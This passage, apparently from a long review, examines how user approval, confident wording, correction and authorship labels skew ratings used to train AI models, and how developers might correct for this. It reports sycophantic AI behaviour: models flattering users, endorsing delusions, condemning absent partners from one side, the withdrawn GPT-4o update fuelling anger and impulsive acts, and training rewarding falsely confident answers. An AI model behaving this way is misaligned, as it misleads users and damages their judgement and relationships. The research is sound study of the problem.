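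Approval also raised ratings among plainly worded answers, where its effect was the 0.64 shown in the table. Among warm answers, the figures in the 2025 preprint imply an effect of only about 0.22, because a friendly tone raised the ratings of disapproving answers and slightly lowered those of approving ones. The difference between the two effects could be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.05. But it's still possible that people will forgive a correction, or even like it, if it's given kindly.

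### Correction that engages with the user

Psychologists call speech receptive if it shows that the speaker has thought about the other person's view, even while disagreeing with it. Receptive speakers acknowledge that view, point out common ground, hedge their own claims and phrase things positively. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests for sycophancy often wrongly count these habits as flattery.

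They illustrate the difference between engagement and deference with a man who says he likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. Suppose the model would otherwise judge the poem poor. If it replies that it can see why he likes the poem but thinks it has serious flaws, it has engaged with his view without changing its own verdict. If it replies only that it likes the poem, it has deferred to him by letting his view change its verdict, though such a curt reply hardly engages with that view.

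Isley and co-authors held the verdict fixed in their experiment, which they had to do to find out what people think of engagement alone.

Two hundred people each read five posts in which the writer described a conflict and asked whether he was in the wrong. Under each post were two replies that both said he was. One was written by a Reddit user or an AI model, and the other was an AI system's more receptive rewrite of it, about the same length.

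Participants preferred the rewrites. When a person had written the original reply, they rated the rewrite 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They also thought the asker would be more likely to listen to the rewrite, and said they would rather take their own problem to whoever wrote it. Both judgments averaged about 1 on a scale from −2 (the original) to +2 (the rewrite).

Participants first said whether they thought the person who asked was in the wrong, and in 62% of cases they thought so. In those cases they rated the rewrite 1.66 points higher for quality, so people who agreed with the criticism liked the receptive version at least as much as others did. This suggests that they were not simply indulging him, and it is good evidence that pleasure in how an answer reads can reflect a real merit in the answer. If a person is more likely to listen to a correction that acknowledges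 his side, the acknowledgement makes the correction better.

It is less clear how far this carries over to training. Comments on that forum are often harsh, which leaves much room for improvement. When an AI model had written the original, the rewrite led by only 0.13 points, and most comparisons used in training are between two answers from models. The participants were also predicting whether somebody else would listen, and nobody asked the people who had posted. The rewrites may also have been more fluent as well as more receptive.

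These results complement those of Cheng and her co-authors. One study changed the verdict and found that people rate approval higher, while the other found that they rate engagement higher even when the verdict stays the same. In ordinary rating data, the preferred answer may have offered both approval and engagement.

### Whether current models still defer

The same distinction affects how developers measure sycophancy. Isley and colleagues scored replies on four common indicators of it, including validation and positivity. Three of the indicators came from ELEPHANT, a test that Cheng and several of her co-authors had built. More receptive replies scored higher for sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.64. When an AI system rewrote human replies to be more receptive, their sycophancy scores rose sharply, although the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. A company that trained its model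 to score low on such indicators might make it brusque. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the *Science* study, which counted whether a reply endorsed the user's action.

Isley and colleagues propose measuring deference by giving a model the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account in the third person. Each pair of verdicts gets a score:

- 1 if the model blames the user more in the third-person version,
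- 0 if it blames him less,
- ½ if the verdict is the same.

A model whose judgments don't depend on who is asking has an average of 0.5. Suppose a model judges the user more leniently in 12 of 100 cases when he tells the story himself, more harshly in 6, and the same in the other 82. Each unchanged case counts as half, so the model's score is (12 + 41) / 100, or 0.53.

On this measure, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all released in 2026, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56. Scores near 0.5 are encouraging, but a model that told everyone they had done nothing wrong would also score 0.5, because its verdict would never change. The measure detects favouritism towards whoever is asking but not general leniency, which is closer to what the *Science* study measured. Isley and colleagues warn that their figures do not prove the models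 are independent in general.

They also found that engagement and deference tend to rise together. Instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its deference score from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When they instead had each model reach its verdict first and then rephrase the answer, both became much more receptive, and their deference scores stayed within about 0.01 of where they had started. So a model can become more receptive without deferring more, but a developer who rewards only a receptive manner may also get more deferential verdicts.

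### What users approve of in real conversations

Experiments use answers that researchers wrote or arranged. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead looked at real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. They searched for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting his beliefs about reality, replacing his moral judgements with the model's, or handing over to the model actions that ought to express his values. A language model rated the conversations for this potential so that the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

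In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Milder cases were much more common when people discussed their private lives, and around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem. In some, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In others, it wrote whole messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

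Sharma and his co-authors also studied a separate set of conversations in which users had given Claude feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate.

Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing the problem in the data that companies actually collect, but it has weaknesses. A conversation with the potential to disempower someone may not harm them. For example, someone who asks for help with a painful message and gets a good one may be well served. Sharma and colleagues say that the ratings could reflect a real wish to defer. If people also give more thumbs-up in conversations about their relationships than in ones about software, some of the difference in ratings comes from the subject rather than from disempowerment, so the fairest comparison is between conversations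 on the same subject.

A few users did come back and say how things had turned out. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it, typically saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users had taken up elaborate false beliefs, such as that the police were coordinating surveillance of them, and most still believed them. Asking users for a later verdict would have exposed the first kind of mistake but missed the second, because someone who still believes a false story will still be grateful to whoever confirmed it. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI use, describes a related finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tend to continue when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions, so the length of a conversation is no better than a thumbs-up for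 judging whether the answers served the user well.

### OpenAI's user tests and its uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh users' approval against testers' doubts before releasing a GPT-4o update, which it soon withdrew. A small number of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. The update also did well on the company's standard evaluations, though none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. But some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

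OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the old version on 28 April and later said the launch had been "the wrong call".

The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably made this worse. It couldn't say how much of the problem the ratings had caused, but it also defended them, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

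People who hold the error view can point out that the users' pleasure misled the company, but the testers were also relying on a feeling, and theirs was right. They had noticed something before they could say what it was, much like the raters who feel uneasy about the approving answer to the quarrel. OpenAI concluded that it should have looked into their unease, and it promised to let such impressions block a launch even when the user tests look good. That is close to the examination view. The testers had spent longer with the model than the users had, knew the company's rules for how it should behave, and weren't asking it for comfort.

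### Rating answers to one's own questions

Users who press a thumbs-up button are nearly always rating an answer to their own question. Many people suspect that this makes their ratings more biased than a stranger's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that false beliefs do the most damage here, because a user who asks a question based on a mistaken assumption will judge the answer by the same assumption. If the question is about a quarrel he was in, his self-respect is also at stake, and he has only his own version of events.

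The experiments in *Science* weakly suggest that having a personal stake doesn't make people fonder of approval. Approval raised ratings by 0.46 points when people discussed their own conflicts, and by 0.64 and 0.90 when they imagined being in someone else's. If a personal stake increased the effect, the first number should be the largest. But the experiments differed in too many other ways for this comparison to count as a test. People who imagined a conflict got one blunt verdict, while those who discussed their own had eight polite rounds of conversation. Participants who imagined being the poster were also told to take his side of the story as their own, so they weren't independent raters.

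A direct test would show the same two answers, one approving and one correcting, to the person who asked and to strangers. Suppose that 65% of users choose the approving answer to their own quarrels, but only 45% of strangers do. A reward model fitted to the users' choices would score the approving answer about 0.62 higher than the correcting one, while a model fitted to the strangers' choices would score it about 0.20 lower. The company's choice of raters would therefore determine whether training pushed its AI towards approval or correction.

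To find out why users and strangers differ, the experimenter could add a group of strangers who share the user's mistake, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat. If these strangers choose the agreeing answer as often as the user does, the false belief explains his choice. If they choose it less often, some of his preference probably comes from wanting to have been right. For a quarrel, the experimenter could show some strangers the friend's account as well as the user's.

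If users and strangers rated an answer differently, the users wouldn't necessarily be biased. The user knows what his friend said to provoke him and whether he could bring himself to follow the advice. Strangers have no pride at stake, but they may prefer a stern answer because they won't have to act on it.

### Comparing ratings with later outcomes

Ratings, intentions and a few expressions of regret don't directly show whether an answer served someone badly. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that students who see their AI tutor as sycophantic also tend to depend on it more and have less autonomy as learners. These are only associations, and students who already depend on a tutor may judge its sycophancy differently.

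Following the same people over time would give better evidence. The participants in the *Science* experiments can't provide it, because the live chat ended with an explanation that the experimenters had assigned the model's opinion. That explanation would have undone much of any lasting effect.

A new study could recruit people in the middle of a minor conflict with a friend and randomly assign them an answer that approves of their behaviour, one that corrects them while showing openness to their view, or one that sets out both sides without a verdict. They would rate the answer immediately, then rate it again a month later and say whether they had apologised and how the friendship was going. With everyone's consent, the experimenters would ask the friend too.

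If the approving answer had the highest ratings on the first day but fell behind a month later, the first ratings would have rewarded the wrong answer. If it still had the highest ratings, and the friendships were doing as well as in the other groups, people's lower willingness to apologise would matter less than it seems to now. Some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. If the receptive correction was rated as highly as the approving answer on the first day, developers could stop rewarding approval without making users unhappy.

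The results might also conflict, with users still pleased with the approving answer while their friends reported that the friendship had got worse. The high ratings would then match what the users still thought later, and a developer would have to decide how much weight to give to friends who never took part in the conversation.

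## Do authority, correction and authorship labels change ratings?

Raters react to status as well as to whether an answer pleases them. The user who asks about his harsh message may trust the answer that corrects him because it sounds like a therapist, or resent it because he thinks software has no right to judge him. He may also value either answer less once he learns that no person wrote it. Such reactions deserve weight only if tone, presumption or authorship is relevant to how good the answer is.

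### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries under instructions that the raters couldn't see. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative, as if it knew the topic very well. Paid raters, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample themselves.

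| Instruction to the model | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In cautious answers, raters marked factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in authoritative answers they marked them less than a tenth as often. The researchers' rates are rough because they checked at most about 60 answers for each instruction. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

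The researchers also asked for answers in simple or complex language. They found fewer factual errors in the complex answers (18.6%) than in the simple ones (25.0%), but raters marked errors at about the same rate in both. Complexity may therefore have been a sign of accuracy that raters didn't use. They trusted a confident tone instead, even though it wasn't linked to accuracy.

Asking raters to judge facts separately doesn't fully stop their overall impression of an answer from affecting that judgment. To check raters' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer written for a different prompt. Raters called it irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, though its facts were no worse. Their bad impression of the answer seems to have lowered their rating of its facts, much as a confident tone may raise it.

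The evidence that training makes models more assertive is preliminary. More assertive answers had higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but people may perceive better answers as more assertive. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. The two models also differed in other ways, so the training method may not be the cause.

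The newer *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) isolates the effect of wording better by hiding the answer itself. Bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". They then decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied too much on confident wording in all five languages tested. Earlier research found that people rely even more on plain statements with no expression of certainty, so deleting words like "definitely" from a model's answers may not help.

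Reward models show a similar weakness, although rating an answer isn't the same as deciding whether to rely on it. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite pairs of answers that people had already compared, making the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. Another model checked that the better answer was still better. Seven reward models each reversed between 6% and 28% of the judgements they had originally got right. AI judges that give their verdicts in words reversed between 6% and 68%. These systems may have picked up the weakness from human ratings, but the test can't show where it came from.

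### When a confident voice is fair evidence

Experts are right more often than amateurs, and people usually sound surer when they know what they are talking about. So a rater who can't check the dose of a medicine can reasonably trust the answer that sounds like a pharmacist's. Smith warned that respect for rank is easily mistaken for respect for wisdom, but people of high rank are sometimes wise. Sounding like an expert is a useful cue only if it predicts quality among the answers she is rating, however well it works among pharmacists.

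There is a simple way to say how much weight the cue deserves. Suppose that a confident answer and a hedged one contradict each other, that exactly one is right, and that the rater can't tell which from the content. Let *p* be the share of confident answers that are right and *q* the share of hedged ones. If the chance of each being right depends only on its wording, the log-odds that the confident answer is the right one are

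ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

In a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that accuracy justifies between confident and hedged answers is the difference in their log-odds of being right. If confident answers are right 85% of the time and hedged ones 78%, the gap is 0.47, and when exactly one answer in a pair is right, it is the confident one about 62% of the time. If both kinds are right equally often, the gap is zero and confidence doesn't help the rater pick the right answer. With the error rates that Hosking and colleagues found, the gap is about −0.83, so when exactly one of the two answers is free of factual errors, it would be the cautious one about 70% of the time.

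A confident tone can be a sign of accuracy in some models but not others. When Rathi and colleagues had models answer exam questions and say how certain they were, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, though about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models were no more accurate when they sounded sure, and 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers were wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that in the smaller Llama model, different phrases corresponded to only weakly distinct levels of internal confidence. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

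A cue that passes the test before training may fail it afterward. If the reward gap is 0.47 and τ is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by about 110. The model will sound sure on many questions it gets wrong, so its tone will be a much weaker sign that an answer is correct. A pharmacist who is often confidently wrong loses customers, but adding "definitely" to a model's answer carries no such penalty. A developer who decides to let confidence count should therefore remeasure *p* and *q* after each round of training.

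### Being corrected, refused or praised

Very few experiments measure how being contradicted by an AI system affects a person's ratings. The most direct is *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), in which 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change, while staying respectful. Two were instructed to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and the last had no special instructions.

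Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and trusted it less than the version without instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable version.

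Participants didn't rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the one without instructions, but contradiction clearly lowered ratings. This suggests that irritation at disapproval may affect ratings more than pleasure at approval, two effects the *Science* experiments couldn't separate. It is only a hint, because the version without instructions was already quite agreeable. On one set of questions it endorsed the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly agreeable one. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a modest increase in ratings from flattery.

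The experiment changed the manner and the amount of disagreement together, so we can't tell from it whether the people who felt disrespected were right. They were reporting a real fault if the accuracy-first version was brusque despite its instructions. But if it was courteous and merely disagreed, they may have seen a slight, in Aristotle's sense, where there was none.

People's own accounts suggest that they object both to a chatbot's tone and to being questioned at all. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants described a chatbot that challenged their choices. Some called it "snarky" or "rude". One found it strange that it would question a decision not to vote, which sounds more like an objection to being questioned. Another felt "like I was being shamed". The tone also made some participants doubt the chatbot's competence. That reaction is the most worrying for ratings, because a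 person who has taken offence may give an answer lower marks for accuracy as well as tone.

Refusals are harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues found that, of ten kinds of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings the most, and much more than getting a fact wrong. But a refusal gives the user no answer, which is reason enough for a low rating, and these raters hadn't written the requests, so their own pride wasn't at stake. An experimenter could measure offence by comparing users' ratings of two equally unhelpful refusals, one hinting that the user has bad intentions and the other saying only that the system lacks the information. If users who had asked innocent questions rated the suspicious refusal lower, the difference would come from the insult, and their complaint would be fair.

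### The name on the text

An experimenter can change an authorship label without changing the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They paired 30 of Queneau's versions, in English translation, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Then they asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage in each pair suited the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

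| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's share of the choices by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 among the AI models. In a reward model fitted to these choices, the swap would shift the score gap between the same two passages by about 0.56 for people and 1.44 for AI models. Queneau's fame may explain part of the effect in people, since the label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test only on AI models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar effect.

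One of the 30 styles had a rule that anyone could check, a ban on the letter *e*. Queneau's translator kept to it, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. The AI models chose GPT-4's passage 29% of the time when it was labeled as GPT-4's and 64% of the time when it was labeled as Queneau's. For people, the share fell from 39% to 18%. That drop could be chance, since each group had just over 30 people, but there is no sign that Queneau's name led them to overlook the broken rule. Labels may sway people less when there is something definite to check.

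The AI models also gave reasons for their choices, and the reasons often changed with the labels. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's passages. When a model cited the style's formal rules under both sets of labels, it cited them in favour of a different passage about 30% of the time. For arguments about clarity, the figure was only 9%. People didn't have to give reasons, so nobody knows whether theirs would have changed too.

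Most other label experiments with people found similar effects. Haverals and Martin cite studies in which people found articles less trustworthy, arguments less convincing and music less moving when they believed a machine had made them. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, mentions an experiment in which referees judged a paper more novel, more relevant and clearer when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. One exception is a study described by Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. Machine-learning experts rated human, AI-edited and AI-written summaries of papers, and those who knew which was which gave all three higher ratings than those who had to guess.

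When a reply is meant to comfort someone, part of its value may depend on who wrote it. If the user in the quarrel feels better because he thinks a person took the trouble to understand him, he loses something real when he learns that software wrote the reply, so a lower rating need not reflect a mistake about the text. When a reply states the dose of a medicine, its author should matter only as evidence of whether the dose is right.

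### Labels without a human rater

Author names also change the ratings given by AI judges, which have no status to protect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged 30 short blog posts that the three models had written. Labeling a post "Claude" tended to raise its ratings and labeling it "Gemini" tended to lower them, whichever model had written it. False labels changed the share of votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but scores for particular qualities by at most 12.

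That was a small study of models that companies have since replaced. Popov's newer, much larger study found smaller effects. He asked three recent models to score the writing in identical documents with different filenames, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". On four of his own texts, an AI name lowered the average score from two models and raised it from the third, by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10 in each case. On 90 AI-written texts, all three models scored the texts about 0.12 points lower under AI names than under human names.

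An average effect of 0.12 can include larger shifts for individual texts. A rival company's name raised one judge's score for an essay about chess by 0.77 points and lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11. Because the shift varies with the text, it doesn't cancel out when two answers with the same label are compared, and a developer can't remove it by adding a constant to every score.

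Leysen and colleagues tested a label that might carry real information. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews. No reviewer gave significantly lower ratings when the statement mentioned AI help with writing, code or research. Three did when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six did when it said that AI had done everything. In that last case, the drop ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest drop, but it lowered its rating by only 0.51 points when it had to write a review before giving a number.

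The penalty may not all be bias, even though the papers were identical. A reader can't tell from a paper whether the experiments ran as described, and a statement about who ran them may be relevant to that. The statement that AI had done everything was also the only statement of AI use without the authors' promise to take responsibility. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to check the code and data, and shouldn't lower the rating by itself, and Brady would probably agree. But a reviewer who can't check still has to give a rating, and the right rating depends on how often such papers are wrong, which the experiment didn't measure. Haverals and Martin's results are easier to call bias, because readers can judge from the text alone whether a passage suits a style.

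### What blind rating removes

The obvious remedy is to hide the label. Saraf and colleagues recommend this for AI judges, and Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could keep requiring statements about AI use but hide them from AI reviewers. Blind rating takes little effort, and it completely removes the effect of a name if nothing else reveals the author.

Removing authorship labels leaves the tone of the text unchanged. Popov points out that favourite words and cadence are harder to remove than a filename. On unlabelled texts, two of his three AI judges favoured writing by models from their own company, by 0.34 and 0.55 points, after he adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each model wrote. The third marked its own company's texts down by 0.28 points. All three effects were larger in size than the average effect of the names.

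Blinding also doesn't remove confident wording or the experience of being corrected. The user who reads that his message was unfair can feel judged without a label, and he already knows he is talking to software. A developer could have a model rewrite every answer in the same neutral tone before anyone rates it, but that would remove confidence where it is informative, along with the receptive phrasing that Isley and colleagues' participants thought would make a person more likely to listen.

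### Comparing the weight people give with the weight a cue deserves

An experiment could estimate how much of raters' deference to confident answers is justified. The experimenter would first use questions with known answers to measure how often a model is right when it sounds sure and when it hedges, which gives the weight that confidence deserves. She would then reword the answers so that tone was unrelated to accuracy, and ask raters to compare them. If raters chose the confident version 71% of the time, they would be giving confidence a weight of about 0.90. If it deserved 0.47, roughly half of their deference would be error, and a developer who removed all of that deference would lose useful information.

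To test reactions to correction, an experimenter could word the same correction in a curt, a neutral and a receptive way, and ask both the person who made the mistake and strangers to rate each version. If only the person who made the mistake gave the neutral version a low rating, pride would be the likely reason. If strangers also disliked the curt version, the wording would be at fault. To test authorship labels, the experimenter could swap the labels on real work and then check which pieces were sound, for instance by rerunning the experiments in a sample of papers.

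The quarrel has no known correct answer, so nobody can calculate exactly how much weight raters should give a therapist's tone. The experimenter could still ask experienced mediators to judge plainly worded versions of many such answers, then check whether the answers that originally sounded like a therapist's gave better advice.

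## Can feeling be separated from quality in the rating data?

Developers usually have a large set of comparisons that people have already made, and they can't ask mediators to judge reworded versions of every answer. If emotional reactions are errors, developers should be able to estimate how far a feeling shifted those ratings and subtract the shift. But if emotions are judgements of value, the subtraction may also remove some of the information about quality.

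### Adding tone to the regression

The best-known correction comes from Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes to estimate one strength for each model, instead of one reward for each answer, and ranks the models by strength.

In 2024 the site's researchers suspected that some models were winning votes with long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added style to the formula:

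log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The regression estimates γ and the models' strengths together. If two models are equally good but one wins more often because it writes longer answers, γ should account for the extra wins and their strengths should come out equal. The researchers measured each difference in style as a share of the two answers' total, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500.

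Controlling for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and the leader stayed the same. Such changes call for some caution because models near the top are often almost tied. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, removing a well-chosen 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first.

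*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added each answer's emoji count and tone as features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table gives the coefficients from two regressions, one with all the features and one with only emojis and tone.

| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
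|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Voters liked cheerful answers and disliked neutral and mildly negative ones. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The blogger Sean Goedecke reports that the experimental Llama, which seemed tuned to write very long answers full of emojis, had ranked 2nd on the site, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd. Judging by the coefficients, the emojis probably did little to help it.

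In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but tone explains only a small part of that. Assuming that the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, and that one answer in ten is very positive and half are neutral, a very positive tone alone would win about 53% of otherwise even contests against neutral answers. The rest of the advantage would come from the length and formatting of very positive answers and the strength of the models that write them.

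### What the regression can't see

The main weakness of this method is that the coefficients depend on which other features the regression includes. The two columns of the table show that the coefficient for a very positive tone falls by about a third, from 0.0419 to 0.0285, when length and formatting are added. So part of the apparent preference for cheerfulness was a preference for long, formatted answers. In the 2024 analysis, the coefficient for lists also fell, from 0.111 to 0.031, when length was added. Neither regression includes accuracy, and nobody knows how much further the coefficients would fall if it did.

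Both posts warn that the data are observational and that other causes may be involved. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. In 2024 the group said it hoped to run randomised trials.

LMArena, as the site was then called, published sample answers for each tone, and they show how easily tone gets mixed up with content. The "negative" sample answers a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. It tells the user that there was no need to say Sally was a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected that answer may have disliked the pedantry or noticed the error. The "very negative" sample replies to someone who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It says that this never happened and that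 the question is nonsense. This bluntly corrects a false premise, so a regression that treats the answer's tone as style also treats part of the correction as style.

A single coefficient also averages over very different requests. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask the model to insult them. Oprea and Bâra (2026) found something similar in *Preference learning in shades of gray* when they gave reward models four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it refused. The models' scores for picking the preferred answer rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each measurement had only a weak effect alone, but their interactions mattered. The effect of warmth probably depends on the request too, since warmth suits an answer about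 a bereavement better than one about a tax form.

### A small example

Controlling for warmth can also remove quality, as an example with four answers shows. Raters add one point for each point of quality and a bonus of 0.2 for warmth, and the developer wants to remove that bonus. The warm answers are also better, perhaps because the writers who made the effort to be kind also put more care into the advice.

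| Answer | Quality | Raters' reward | Reward after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Warm 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |

The developer can see the rewards and the tone but not the quality. The plain answers have an average reward of 0.5 and the warm ones 1.7, so a regression on warmth gives a coefficient of 1.2. The developer subtracts 1.2 from both warm answers. Only 0.2 of that was bias, so the correction also removes 1.0 of reward that came from quality.

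After the correction, the best answer, Warm 2, ties with Plain 2. On quality alone, Warm 2 should win about 73% of the time. Raters preferred it 77% of the time, so the uncorrected ratings were much more accurate than the corrected ones. The other warm answer is as good as Plain 2 but now ties with the worst answer.

Arena's regression partly protects against this because it gives each model its own strength. If one model is both warmer and better, its strength can absorb the difference in quality. But the problem returns if each model's warm answers also tend to be its better ones. A developer with a separate measure of quality could add it to the regression, which would then give warmth its correct coefficient of 0.2. But that measure is missing for the user's quarrel.

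### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues, who worked out when training makes a model agree more with mistaken users, also derived the smallest correction that stops it.

Let m₁ be the average of e^(reward/τ), the weight that ideal training gives an answer, over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common when m₁ is larger than m₀. Subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides m₁ by e^(λ/τ), and the two averages become equal when

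λ = τ × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is already no larger than m₀, λ is zero. The corrected reward is the old reward minus λ times agreement, where agreement is 1 for an answer that endorses the mistaken belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model less, measured by KL divergence, than any other that keeps agreement from rising. It doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against each other or how correcting answers rank against each other.

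In the earlier example where every agreeing answer scored 0.12 more than every correcting one, λ is 0.12, and the model keeps agreeing 30% of the time instead of 59%. When the rewards are more spread out, λ depends on how hard the developer trains. In the example where one correcting answer in ten scored 5, λ is about 0.37 at a τ of 10 and zero at a τ of 1. A developer who changes τ therefore has to recalculate λ.

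The penalty stops training from increasing agreement but doesn't reduce the agreement already there. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose one value for all prompts in which the user is mistaken. This keeps average agreement steady, but agreement may still rise on some questions and fall on others.

The correction also needs a list of prompts on which the user is wrong and a way to detect whether an answer agrees with the user, and both are hard to get. The user must be wrong because penalizing agreement with people who are right would teach the model to contradict them. An AI judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a probe that reads the language model's internal activity could detect agreement. But an answer can endorse a belief through what it mentions, and it is hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement.

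A small gap in the detector matters because training shifts the model toward the agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose it misses one in five, the tactful ones that never quite say "you're right". With the same numbers as before and a λ of 0.12, agreement rises from 30% to 39%. All of the growth is in these tactful answers, which go from 6% of all answers to about 17%.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and made the selected answers less sycophantic. This result is encouraging, at least for questions of fact.

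### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

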